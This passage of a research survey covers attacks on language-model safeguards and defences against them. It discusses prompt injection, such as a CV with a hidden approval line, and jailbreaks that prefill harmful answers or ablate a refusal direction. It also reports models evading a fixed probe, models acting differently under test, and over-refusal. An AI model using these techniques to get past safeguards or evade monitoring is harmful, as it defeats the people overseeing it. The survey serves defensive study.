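Models that read other people's documents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone places an instruction in material that a model should only read, and the model obeys it. David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. An applicant could hide a line in a CV telling the model to approve it.

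A language model has no equivalent of the parameterized query. It receives the developer's instructions and the applicant's CV as one sequence of tokens, or small pieces of text, and predicts the next token from all of them. Developers can mark the CV as data or train the model to prioritize their own instructions. But David C thinks prompt injection may never be fixed as SQL injection was, because these measures add a distinction that the underlying technology does not inherently make.

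He compares a model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that is tricked into using its authority for someone who has less. Programmers can usually repair a confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises developers to limit the damage by giving a model that reads a stranger's text no more power than they would give the stranger. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a bad use for a language model.

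David C bases this argument on how current models work and does not present it as a proof. It does not rule out that training could make models almost perfectly reliable at telling instructions from data.

### Guarantees from outside the model

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) assumes that agents, which are models that can use tools such as email, will stay vulnerable, and relies on the surrounding software for safety. Its principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action.

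The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate the pattern it follows with a user who asks an assistant to email today's schedule to their boss. One model, which receives the request but not the calendar, writes a short program that reads the calendar, has a second model tidy the text, and sends the result to the boss's address. Ordinary software runs the program. The second model receives the calendar text but cannot use tools. A malicious calendar entry cannot add a recipient or a step, because the first model wrote the program before the second model read the entry.

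Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) explain in *The LLMbda Calculus* that CaMeL also labels data by its source and checks the labels before any sensitive action. They found gaps in this tracking and point out that CaMeL's designers have not proved it correct. They give a computer-checked proof that their own system satisfies a form of noninterference, meaning that changes in untrusted data cannot affect results that the system should protect from it. Deeb and Roger's definition of removal is similar, since it requires that changing a fact make no difference to the weights.

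Both kinds of protection reduce what an agent can do. Garby and colleagues tested CaMeL on banking tasks from AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for prompt injection. With the label checks on, CaMeL completed 18 of 48 runs, about half as many as without them. It blocked every attack in the runs that finished, whereas some attacks succeeded with the checks off. TypeGuard, a system with similar rules, completed 15 of 21 workplace-messaging tasks with its rules off and 8 with them on, and CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. TypeGuard's designers note that many of these tasks require information to move in ways that no secure policy would allow.

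Garby and colleagues recovered most of the lost usefulness by letting the program explicitly mark untrusted data as trusted. Their agent completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL did with its checks on, and only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had told the agent to read a file and pay the bill in it, and the attacker had replaced the file. Without such marking, the system blocks this attack, but it also blocks the payment when the file is genuine. Labels record where data came from, so they can't distinguish the real bill from a false one that comes from the same place. CaMeL's designers excluded such cases from the threats they set out to stop.

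Other attacks remain possible. The malicious calendar entry cannot redirect the email, but it can change what the email says. If a user pastes an attacker's text into the request itself, the planning model reads it and the separation is lost. CaMeL also does not limit what users may ask for, so it does not stop a user from getting help with something dangerous.

These difficulties are common among defenses against prompt injection. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 41 of them, finds that 33 need extra computation and that most cannot support tasks in which the right action depends on what the agent reads during the task. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to be able to offer reliable guarantees with the current kind of language model, and their own designs give up some generality to get guarantees.

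### The missing price

A developer who relies on making attacks difficult needs to know the minimum effort an attack requires. Wolf and colleagues' formula gives only an upper bound on that minimum, because it calculates a prompt length that is sufficient for an attack when a shorter prompt might also work.

A prompt's length is a poor measure of the effort needed to find it, just as a twelve-character password is short but can take a very long time to guess. The theorem establishes only that a suitable prompt exists, not how hard it is to find. Wolf and colleagues found suitable prompts without much trouble, but they had the model's weights and could train copies of it. Their result does not show how long the search would take someone who can only send messages to a company's chatbot.

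Emde and colleagues come closest to guaranteeing a minimum number of attempts an attacker needs. If no prompt gives a particular answer more than a one in 100,000 chance, an attacker needs at least 100,000 attempts on average to get it. No comparable figure exists for the safety training of a general-purpose assistant.

Even a better theorem would need numbers that are hard to obtain. For the mild traits they studied in Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated the starting weight of the bad source at between about one in 66 million and one in ten trillion, and those estimates depend on what they used as a stand-in for that source. For a dangerous capability in a current model, researchers have to measure how difficult an attack is by attempting one.

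## Refusal training and deployed safeguards tested through prompts

Commercial chatbots usually have two defenses against attacks through prompts, the model's training to refuse and the filters that the company runs around the model. Both have improved since 2024. Expert testers have kept getting past them, though on the best-defended subjects this may now take hours rather than minutes.

### How developers train a model to refuse

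Refusal training usually starts with people or other models writing suitable refusals to harmful requests. The developer then fine-tunes the model to predict those refusals token by token, as it learned to predict other text in pretraining. The developer also includes ordinary requests with helpful answers, because a model trained only on refusals may learn to refuse everything.

The next stage uses comparisons. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person or another model picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, which gives an answer y to a request x a score r(x, y). The developer then adjusts the assistant so that, on average, its answers make this quantity as large as possible:

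r(x, y) − c · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here π is the model in training and π₀ is the same model before this stage. The second term penalizes the model for drifting from π₀, and c sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model could learn to write strange text that happens to score well.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without the reward model. Given a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋, the developer minimizes

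−log σ( c · [ log( π(y₊ | x) / π₀(y₊ | x) ) − log( π(y₋ | x) / π₀(y₋ | x) ) ] )

where σ is again an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. In refusal training, y₊ is a refusal and y₋ is a harmful answer. The quantity falls as the refusal becomes more likely than it used to be and the harmful answer less likely.

The formula depends only on the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If training makes the first token of a harmful answer a thousand times less likely, the whole answer becomes a thousand times less likely, even if the model would continue from that token exactly as before.

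Models that write out their reasoning before they answer can also learn to apply written rules. In OpenAI's version, deliberative alignment, a model receives a request with the relevant safety policy and works out how the policy applies before it answers. A second model grades the results against the policy. OpenAI then trains the assistant on the good ones with the policy left out of the prompt, so that the assistant learns to recall the rules unaided. Reinforcement learning follows, with a grader that can read the policy. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), this kind of reasoning helps models follow the company's rules and resist attempts to get around them.

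*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) points out that these methods, which all reward what a model writes, do not examine how the model represents what it is writing.

### The first few tokens

Safety training does seem to rely on the shortcut that the formula allows. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared versions of two small open-weight models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, with and without safety training, using 330 harmful instructions. The safety-trained Llama model began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the safety-trained Gemma model's openings were just as repetitive.

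The researchers then started the replies of the versions without safety training with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let the models continue. The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. These models had already learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so safety training could make them look safe just by getting them to start one.

To find out whether that was what the training had done, Qi and colleagues took a harmful answer to each instruction and compared the two versions' predictions at every position in it. At position k, the difference is

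D_k = Σ p(v) · log( p(v) / q(v) )

where p(v) is the probability that the safety-trained model gives to the next token v, q(v) is the probability that the untrained model gives it, and the sum covers all possible tokens. The measure is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it is zero where the models agree. To take invented numbers, suppose the trained model gives a 96% chance to a first token that starts a refusal, the untrained model gives it 10%, and there is only one alternative. The divergence is then about 3 bits. If the two models make identical predictions by the twentieth token, the divergence there is 0.

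In both pairs of models, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the trained models predicted the rest of it much as the untrained ones did. The chance that the trained models would continue a harmful answer rose from almost zero to more than half as more of the answer was already in place.

Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data. People who write example refusals naturally decline from the start, not after giving half the instructions. Reinforcement learning scores only the answers the model produces. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces the harmful continuation, so there is almost nothing to penalize.

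Researchers have since tried several ways to make models refuse even after a harmful answer has begun. Qi and colleagues trained models on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which often improved resistance to common attacks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that, across three models, preference training in stages suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as much in total as standard DPO did. The gain was nearly as large between the 20th and 100th tokens, where the effect of ordinary safety training has usually faded. Harm becomes easier to detect in a model's activations as a bad answer goes on, and *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) uses that signal to trigger a refusal partway through.

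*Alignment via Training Against Probes* trains on the model's activations, using a probe, a small classifier that reads activations to detect harmful content. When the researchers kept the probe fixed, the model learned to evade it and kept giving harmful answers. When they kept updating the probe, the model became much less harmful, even if an answer had already started badly. But it seldom refused outright. When asked how to make a bomb, one model said that a "bomb" is a very tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas.

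These methods force an attacker to overcome the model's resistance at more points in an answer. They still work by making certain words less likely, and researchers can't tell from those probabilities alone whether the model still has the underlying knowledge.

### What a prompt test can establish

As with other kinds of elicitation, one successful prompt proves that the capability is still there, while failed prompts show only what that tester couldn't elicit. If n independent attempts of the same kind all fail, the tester can be 95% confident that such attempts succeed less than about 3/n of the time, which is 0.3% after a thousand failures. An attacker who makes ten thousand attempts of that kind could still succeed, and the bound doesn't apply to other kinds of attempts.

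On a fixed list of attacks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8% of high-risk biology requests, while GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 97.3%. For cybersecurity requests, the rate rose from 59% to 91.5%. But OpenAI had built the list from attacks designed to beat its earlier models, so the comparison exaggerates the improvement. Astra's own scores are more convincing because OpenAI generated half of the attacks with an attacker model that it had not used in training.

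These tests also left out the filters that protect Astra in use. Even so, the 8.5% of cybersecurity attacks that still worked on the model alone matter more than you would expect from the average, because an attacker can keep using one that works instead of picking attacks at random.

OpenAI therefore also uses attackers that adapt to the model's replies, and it counts the model as successful only if it resists every attempt within a set budget. This is a demanding standard, because a model that resists 99% of independent attempts has only a 37% chance of resisting 100 in a row. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too.

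In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defenses, most of which had near-zero failure rates in their original evaluations. By adapting their attacks to each defense, they got past most of them more than 90% of the time. A low failure rate is therefore weak evidence that a defense is robust unless the testers knew how it worked and tried hard to beat it.

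Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often than before, so a model that refuses a request in a test may still comply with it in real use.

### Filters on inputs and outputs

An input classifier is a model that screens users' requests and blocks those it classifies as disallowed. An output classifier screens the assistant's answers in the same way, often while the assistant is still writing them. Someone who wants forbidden help must get the assistant to provide it and get both the request and the answer past the classifiers. These filters don't change the assistant's weights, so they can't remove a capability from it.

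For GPT-5.6, OpenAI uses a fast classifier to pick out conversations about biology or cybersecurity and a slower reasoning model to decide which of those to block. In the two larger versions, another classifier monitors the assistant's activations and can pause an answer for a separate check. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the whole system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones.

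Anthropic published its first results for filters of this kind in a 2025 paper, *Constitutional Classifiers*. 183 testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works for many forbidden requests, and none found one. However, the prototype they tested refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A revised version raised refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by about 24%. In a public trial in February 2025, four participants got answers to all eight test questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

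The successor system described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) refused 0.05% of real traffic. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on it and found one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. So Anthropic cut mistaken refusals substantially without an obvious loss of protection, although the hours are hard to compare with those spent on the earlier system because the testers and targets were different.

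Anthropic accepted more mistaken blocks for Claude Fable 5, launched in June 2026. It sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign. Its classifiers are meant to block the two most dangerous categories, and they also block a large part of the third and some benign requests as a "safety margin". A wider margin lets fewer dangerous requests through but blocks more harmless ones. Anthropic explains that the system passes blocked requests to an older, weaker model, so a mistaken block inconveniences the user less than a flat refusal would.

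Bansal reports in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards* that outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, and that the system used the weaker model less than 5% of the time, including for requests the classifiers were right to catch. Within days of the launch, a researcher claimed to have broken the safeguards. According to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic replied that the demonstration had not got past the classifiers.

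In tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, OpenAI's stricter safeguards also led to more refusals of harmless requests. Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the share of harmless requests refused also rose, from 1% to 4.7%. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity.

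OpenAI offers vetted defenders a version of Astra with fewer restrictions, called Daybreak Blue. Under the standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing an exploit to show that a flaw was real, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue. Defenders need this capability, so OpenAI plainly did not try to remove it, and its safeguards control who can use it.

### How much harder attacks have become

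The clearest measurements of jailbreaking effort come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two systems released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first system and more than 7 hours in the second, about 40 times as long. The first jailbreak was already public, but the second required a new technique. The Institute expects a novice to need far longer.

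This comparison shows that safeguards can become much harder to defeat, but it covers only two systems and one of the most heavily defended subjects. The Institute found that basic, widely known jailbreaks still worked on some other recent systems, and that well-defended systems often had much weaker safeguards outside biology. Some answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

More capable models were not much safer either. In data from a public competition, a model's score on a standard science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attack. The Institute concludes that resistance depends mainly on how much effort a company puts into its defenses.

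It had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and the answers they produced were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. So the safeguards made the capability harder to reach but did little to reduce it once a tester bypassed them.

In 2026, the Institute tested GPT-5.6 over several rounds. It found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours, and they appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to fix each jailbreak it received, but the Institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

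Unlike a real attacker, the testers could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, the reasoning of the model that decides what to block, and the classifiers' verdicts as they came in. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that access to the company's classifier scores helped government testers find weaknesses faster. An outsider might therefore need much longer than the Institute did, but a popular service has many more potential attackers than any institute has testers.

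OpenAI also searched for jailbreaks automatically, using more than 700,000 GPU hours. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks in a cybersecurity test under the best universal jailbreak the search found, almost the same as the 83.6% it solved without a jailbreak. With the original safeguards on, it solved 10% under the jailbreak, and after OpenAI made changes it solved none. Yet the Institute's experts often needed only hours to develop their own jailbreaks. The effort spent on a failed search by one method is therefore a poor guide to the effort an attack by another method would take.

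Two months later, Astra did better. Four private testing organizations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one, even though OpenAI told them which part of its system had blocked each attempt. OpenAI itself found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and it added defenses against them. These results and those on new attackers suggest that Astra is considerably harder to break than GPT-5.6, but they cover only the people and methods that OpenAI used.

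At an assumed rate of $200 an hour, the Institute's 7 hours would cost $1,400, which is still not much. Skill may be scarcer than money, since few people can develop a new universal jailbreak against a well-defended system.

### Whether a high cost is enough

A safeguard can prevent an attack without being unbreakable, if it makes the attack a bad bargain. Let C be the cost of the work, q the chance that the company detects the attacker, L what the attacker then loses, p the chance of success and V the value of success. A calculating attacker gives up when

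C + qL > pV

Suppose a criminal thinks a jailbreak has a 50% chance of working and would bring in $5,000 if it did, so the attempt is worth $2,500. Against a weak safeguard, the criminal needs ten minutes of work at $60 an hour and runs a 5% risk of losing accounts worth $1,000. The expected cost is $10 + $50 = $60, so the attack is worth trying. Now suppose a stronger safeguard raises the work to 40 hours and the risk of detection to 30%. The expected cost is then $2,400 + $300 = $2,700, which is more than the attempt is worth, so the criminal is better off not trying.

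OpenAI thinks universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type, and its plans depend partly on making them take considerable time and effort to find. In biology, it expects an attacker to need detailed help at many stages, so refusals, blocks and account bans can add up to a serious obstacle even if some answers get through.

OpenAI makes a stronger claim about cyberattacks, which can take a model hundreds of turns. It argues that if every turn needs its own jailbreak, the attacker's effort rises exponentially with the number of turns. That depends on whether the attacker can retry a failed turn. If each turn succeeds 90% of the time, the chance that 50 turns all succeed on the first try is about 0.5%. But an attacker who can retry failed turns needs about 56 attempts on average, so the effort grows only in proportion to the number of turns.

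If each failure also carries a 30% risk of an account ban, however, the attacker completes the 50 turns only about 19% of the time, and that chance shrinks exponentially as the task gets longer. The argument therefore relies on detection at least as much as on refusal. It fails if the attacker can open another account, and it does not apply to a universal jailbreak that works on every turn, which is why OpenAI concentrates on finding those.

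Cheap AI labor weakens the case for relying on cost to deter attacks. If AI cut the cost of the criminal's 40 hours by 90%, the total would fall from $2,700 to $540, and the attack would be profitable again. OpenAI already uses a model called GPT-Red to find jailbreaks, and reports that its newer attackers achieve more with the same amount of computing. AI also weakens software defenses that rely on attacks being tedious. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defense should not count as secure in the way encryption is if a cluster of processors can break it in a day.

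Defenders benefit from AI too. OpenAI trained Astra partly on attacks that its own models had produced. But if labor becomes almost free, deterrence has to come from qL, the expected loss from detection. In the example, even certain detection would cost the criminal only $1,000, well below the $2,500 the attempt is worth. Companies would therefore have to make access harder to replace, for instance by verifying customers' identities, as OpenAI does for its most sensitive cybersecurity features.

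Once someone has found a jailbreak, other people can use it without repeating the work. If the criminal's 40 hours produced a method that 100 people shared, the work would cost each of them $24. The Institute's 10-minute result is an example, because the expert only had to find and apply a public technique. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity gives the highest "discoverability" score to a technique that is already public and the lowest to one that takes months of specialist work.

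Sharing a jailbreak also makes it more likely to reach the company, which can then block it. OpenAI and Anthropic both invite reports of jailbreaks and try to fix them. On a hosted service, a shared jailbreak may therefore help people only briefly. Nobody can patch the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, and those people can also easily remove the model's refusals.

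Attackers who value success very highly are even harder to deter. If success were worth $10 million to an attacker with the same 50% chance, the work would have to cost about $5 million to deter them, or 83,000 hours at $60 an hour. A government or a committed terrorist group may not care about losing accounts. These attackers matter for the strongest models because Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 without these classifiers, could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

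The relevant value of a jailbreak is only what it adds to the tools an attacker already has. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at that time would have been severe, but it would add nothing today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

Jailbreaks of any particular capability become less valuable over time as open-weight models catch up. In late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that these models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Once an open model can do the same work, attackers have no reason to spend hours defeating a company's safeguards. The Institute therefore argues that strong safeguards can create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know a capability is coming but most attackers cannot yet use it. Software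 companies could use those months to fix flaws the models have found. The buffer helps less with dangers that take years to prepare for, and it offers little protection if a single early attack could cause a catastrophe.

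## Changes to internal representations

Refusal training adjusts a model based on the text it writes, and prompt-based tests examine only that text. Researchers can also read the activations behind an answer, and several newer safety methods train on activations directly. Their designers hope to change how a model represents harmful material, so that an attacker who gets past the initial refusal still gets nothing useful.

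### How researchers read activations

At each layer, a language model represents each token as a list of often thousands of numbers. This list is a point in a space with one dimension per number. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space. For example, the further a point lies along the direction for "French", the more strongly the model represents the text as French. This is a working hypothesis, and some concepts seem to fit curved surfaces better than straight lines.

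Researchers use probes, the small classifiers mentioned earlier, to look for many properties of a text besides harmfulness, such as its sentiment. A linear probe computes a score

z = w · h + b

where h is the activation, w is a list of weights that picks out a direction, and b shifts the threshold. Suppose activations had only two numbers, w were (2, −1) and b were −1. A text with the activation (3, 1) would score 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, and a text with the activation (1, 2) would score 2 − 2 − 1 = −1. If a positive score means "harmful", the probe flags only the first text.

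When a probe succeeds, the activations contain enough information to work out the property. Barez and colleagues warn that the model's later layers may never use that information. A complicated probe may also do well by fitting accidental patterns. To check for this, researchers train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels. If it scores 90% on the real labels and 85% on the random ones, most of its success comes from its flexibility.

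Researchers can remove the information from a model's activations and check whether its behavior changes. If it does, that is evidence that the model uses the information. If it doesn't, the result is hard to interpret, because the model may hold the same information in another form.

Researchers can conclude even less from a failed probe. Barez and colleagues call it a misuse of probing to conclude from low accuracy that a model doesn't encode a property. The information may be in a form too complicated for the probe, or in a layer nobody examined. A probe also reads activations, which depend on the prompt, whereas the model stores its knowledge in its weights. A model that outputs facts about Einstein only after a secret password might show no trace of those facts in its activations on any prompt without the password.

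Other tools translate activations into words. Normally a model turns only its last layer's activations into a prediction of the next token. The logit lens applies that final step to an earlier layer. But earlier layers may represent information differently from the last one, so the resulting words can be misleading. The tuned lens learns a correction for each layer, but it tends to show the model's eventual answer instead of the intermediate steps.

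The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, estimates what an activation is likely to make the model write later:

p = softmax( U · norm( J · h ) )

Here J is the average effect that a small change at this layer has on the last layer, norm rescales the result, U gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The lens scores only single tokens, so it can miss a concept that takes several to express. If only "photo" appears, a researcher can't tell whether the model is representing photography or photoperiodism. The lens works best in the middle layers, and its output is noisy near the start of the network.

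### Evidence that fine-tuning adds a thin layer

The description of fine-tuning as a "wrapper" comes from *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2024). They experimented on small models whose skills they knew in advance. They had written a program directly into some of these models, and others had learned simple tasks from artificial data.

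In the main experiment, a model first learned to count how often certain letters appeared in a string. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count only the letter b. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a, so the model could get the right answer by counting a's and adding one. After this training, it often gave wrong answers when asked to count a's, as though it had lost the skill.

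Most of the model's skill at counting a's was still there after fine-tuning. When fine-tuning had made only small changes to the weights, removing 5 to 15 neurons (the network's processing units) restored much of the model's ability to count them. A linear probe could still read the number of a's from the activations. Jain and colleagues concluded that the model had kept its old skill and learned a small adjustment on top of it.

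Probes recovered the old count less accurately, however, when fine-tuning made larger changes to the weights and pretraining had included little practice at the new task. Even then, the learning rate (which sets the size of each adjustment) was only about a tenth of that used in pretraining. The results therefore describe fine-tuning as developers usually do it and don't establish a limit on what further training could achieve.

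The researchers repeated the test on small models that write children's stories. They pretrained models on stories that included plot twists and then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. For comparison, they pretrained another model on stories without any twists. Finally, they trained all the models to write twists and measured how quickly each one learned. One fine-tuning method had cut the share of stories with a twist to 12%, the same as in the model that had never seen one:

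| Model | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned to avoid twists, larger weight changes | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Fine-tuned to avoid twists, smaller weight changes | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never saw a twist | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

All three models looked the same at the start, but the two that had previously learned to write twists relearned the skill much sooner. If fine-tuning had removed the skill, they should have learned at about the same rate as the third model. Writing a story with a twist is very different from giving a dangerous procedure, and these models are tiny by current standards. The experiment is valuable because the researchers controlled what each model had learned, which outsiders can rarely do with a commercial model.

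### The refusal direction

A second result suggested that refusal is separate from the abilities it blocks models from using. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights. In each model, refusal depended largely on a single direction in the activations. When the researchers removed it, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests, and their other abilities changed little. When they strengthened it, the models also refused harmless requests. For example, one declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

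The models could still write the harmful answers, so their safety training had left that capability in place. Arditi and colleagues described current safety fine-tuning as brittle.

Later work found that refusal is more complicated than one direction.

*Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, reviews two findings about how models represent refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) identified families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, so a model can still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak stops it from refusing.

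*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusing unsafe requests and refusing requests that are too vague. Each kind has its own direction in activation space, although they all share a common core. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) examines five models and finds that restoring any one suppressed safety feature rarely brings refusal back, because refusal depends on many features together. Researchers who look only at active features would miss the suppressed ones. These results revise the account of how models refuse, but they give no reason to think that refusal training removes the underlying ability to comply.

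### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tried to use training to disrupt the internal states that produce harmful text. They reasoned that attacks vary endlessly, but each one has to put the model into those states, so if training disrupted them, developers would not need to anticipate every attack.

Their main method, representation rerouting, uses a set of harmful texts and a retain set of harmless ones. For a harmful text, the loss compares the activation h₀ in the original model with the activation h in the model under training:

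L_harm = max( 0, cos(h₀, h) )

The cosine is 1 if the two activations point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If h₀ is (3, 4), for example, then (4, 3) has a cosine of 0.96 and (4, −3) has a cosine of 0. Training pushes the cosine down to zero and gives no reward for going further. For a harmless text, the loss is the distance between the two activations, which keeps them close together:

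L_retain = ‖h₀ − h‖

The total loss is a weighted sum of the two terms. Training starts with almost all the weight on the first term and ends with equal weight on both. The approach developed partly from RMU, an unlearning method that pushes activations toward a random direction.

Zou and colleagues tested two open-weight models with direct requests and nine kinds of attack, some of which needed access to the models' internals. On average, circuit breakers cut the rate of harmful compliance from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral-7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama-3-8B. General ability fell by less than 1%. Ordinary refusal training is weakest when an attack supplies the start of a harmful answer. In that case, circuit breakers cut the rate at which the Llama model continued the answer from 84.9% to 3.3%.

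*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* describes its method as removing the model's ability to produce harmful outputs, but a low rate of successful attacks can't establish that. The paper also tested a monitor that left the model unchanged, read its activations with a probe and stopped any answer that looked harmful. Across five of the tests, the best monitor let through 14.3% of harmful requests for Mistral and 6.8% for Llama, compared with 11.2% and 3.1% for circuit breakers. The monitor had an easier test because the attackers did not try to evade it, but it still came close to the same scores without removing any ability from the model.

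Protection also depended on which harms the training examples covered. A model trained on one category of harm resisted requests in that category well, but resisted requests in more distant categories less well. The tests included only single requests and replies, so the results do not cover long conversations.

### Latent adversarial training

In ordinary adversarial training, developers find prompts that make a model misbehave and train it to respond safely to them. The model may then resist those prompts but still fail on new ones. Latent adversarial training attacks the model's internal activations instead. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo et al., 2024) introduces a version that targets particular kinds of misbehavior.

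Let f be the earlier part of the network and g the rest, so that the model's response to a prompt x is g(f(x)). Training alternates between two steps. The first looks for a small change δ to the activations that makes a harmful answer as likely as possible:

choose δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, to minimize loss( g(f(x) + δ), harmful answer )

The second keeps that change in place and adjusts the weights θ to make a safe answer more likely:

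choose θ to minimize loss( g(f(x) + δ), safe answer )

The limit ε keeps the internal change from overwhelming the model. Because activations represent ideas more abstractly than text does, Sheshadri and colleagues expected one such change to stand in for many different prompts. They hoped training against these changes would remove the parts of the network responsible for the misbehavior.

They applied the method to Llama-3-8B together with a similar one that perturbs the model's inputs. The average success rate across five kinds of attack was 21.8% for the original model, 7.2% after further refusal training, and 2.2% with the two methods added. The model's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. On an older Llama model, the approach roughly matched or beat an earlier defense on most measures, using less than one seven-hundredth of the computation. Searching by hand, they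 still found prompts that got past the Llama-3 model.

Researchers tried to remove backdoors that others had planted in five models, which made the models respond harmfully to prompts containing a secret trigger. Preference training alone mostly failed, but adding latent adversarial training greatly reduced the harmful responses in all five models, even when the researchers didn't know the trigger. This result is better evidence of a broad effect than resistance to familiar jailbreaks.

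Sheshadri and colleagues wrote that their results "support but do not yet confirm" the idea that the method removes harmful circuitry. In their unlearning tests, brief retraining recovered an average of 59.9% of the lost performance with the method, compared with 74.7% without it.

A later paper, *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026), argues that existing versions train against too narrow a range of behavior, whereas real jailbreaks elicit many kinds of response. Its method learns several varied internal changes without specifying a harmful answer for each, and it improves resistance to jailbreaks with few extra refusals of harmless requests. If broader training helps, the earlier versions did not block some ways of eliciting the same misbehavior.

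### Training against probes

The work on training against probes, described earlier for its models' odd replies to harmful requests, uses a probe's score as the main training signal. The model writes an answer, one or more probes score the activation at each token, and training lowers the scores. The loss is

L = average over tokens of Σ max( 0, 1 + z_k ) + β · D

where z_k is the score from probe k, and the sum covers all the probes. A score of 2 brings a penalty of 3, a score of −0.5 brings a penalty of 0.5, and a score of −1 or below brings none. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and new models' predictions on harmless conversations, and β sets how strongly training discourages changes there.

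The experiments started with two models that readily answered harmful requests. The models learned to evade a fixed probe. Their activations moved to the harmless side of its boundary, which brought the penalty to zero, but the models' harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Updating the probe after each training step prevented this evasion.

The honesty score of Qwen3-14B, an open-weight reasoning model, rose from 0.47 to as much as 0.75 on a test that pressures a model to contradict its own beliefs, with no loss of general ability. Its answers stayed coherent and often challenged the false premise, whereas many of the safer answers in the harmfulness experiments were disrupted text.

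*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* also reports that new probes could still detect harmfulness after training. The probability that a probe scored a randomly chosen harmful text above a randomly chosen harmless one was 0.88 and 0.89 for the two original models and between 0.85 and 0.90 after training, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

This helps monitoring, because developers can train on activations and still use them to check the model. It is weak evidence for or against removal. Even if training removes a model's knowledge of how to make a weapon, the model should still represent a question about weapons as dangerous, so a probe for harmfulness could work equally well whether or not that knowledge is gone.

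The robustness tests also had a gap, because none of the attacks were adapted to the training method. The paper notes that other researchers have circumvented activation-based defenses by designing attacks against them. It presents its own results as a promising proof of concept.

### Models that refuse alike and differ inside

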